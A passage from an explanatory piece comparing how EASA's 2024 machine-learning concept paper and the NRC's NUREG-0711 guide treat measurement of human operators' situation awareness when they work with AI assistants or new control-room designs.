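The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses SA more directly. The human-AI teaming section of its 2024 concept paper on machine learning includes a design objective that the system should reinforce the user's own situation awareness. A developer would need some evidence of that, and probe scores are an obvious choice, but the objective doesn't set a minimum score for users. Passing the kind of controller's exam that Carvell and colleagues give AI agents would not be enough, because the exam doesn't measure what a controller working beside the assistant knows.

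The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes furthest in NUREG-0711, the guide its staff use to review the human factors work behind a control room. Before approval, the applicant tests the complete design with operating crews in a realistic simulator. The guide calls for these tests to measure situation awareness as well as workload, plant performance and how well the crew performs its tasks. Because the document is guidance, an applicant can propose and justify another method.

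NUREG-0711 leaves the choice of SA measure and the acceptance criteria to the applicant. It also separates measures that decide whether a design passes from diagnostic ones that help explain the results. If an applicant treats SA as diagnostic, a crew's poor score needs an explanation but doesn't by itself fail the design.
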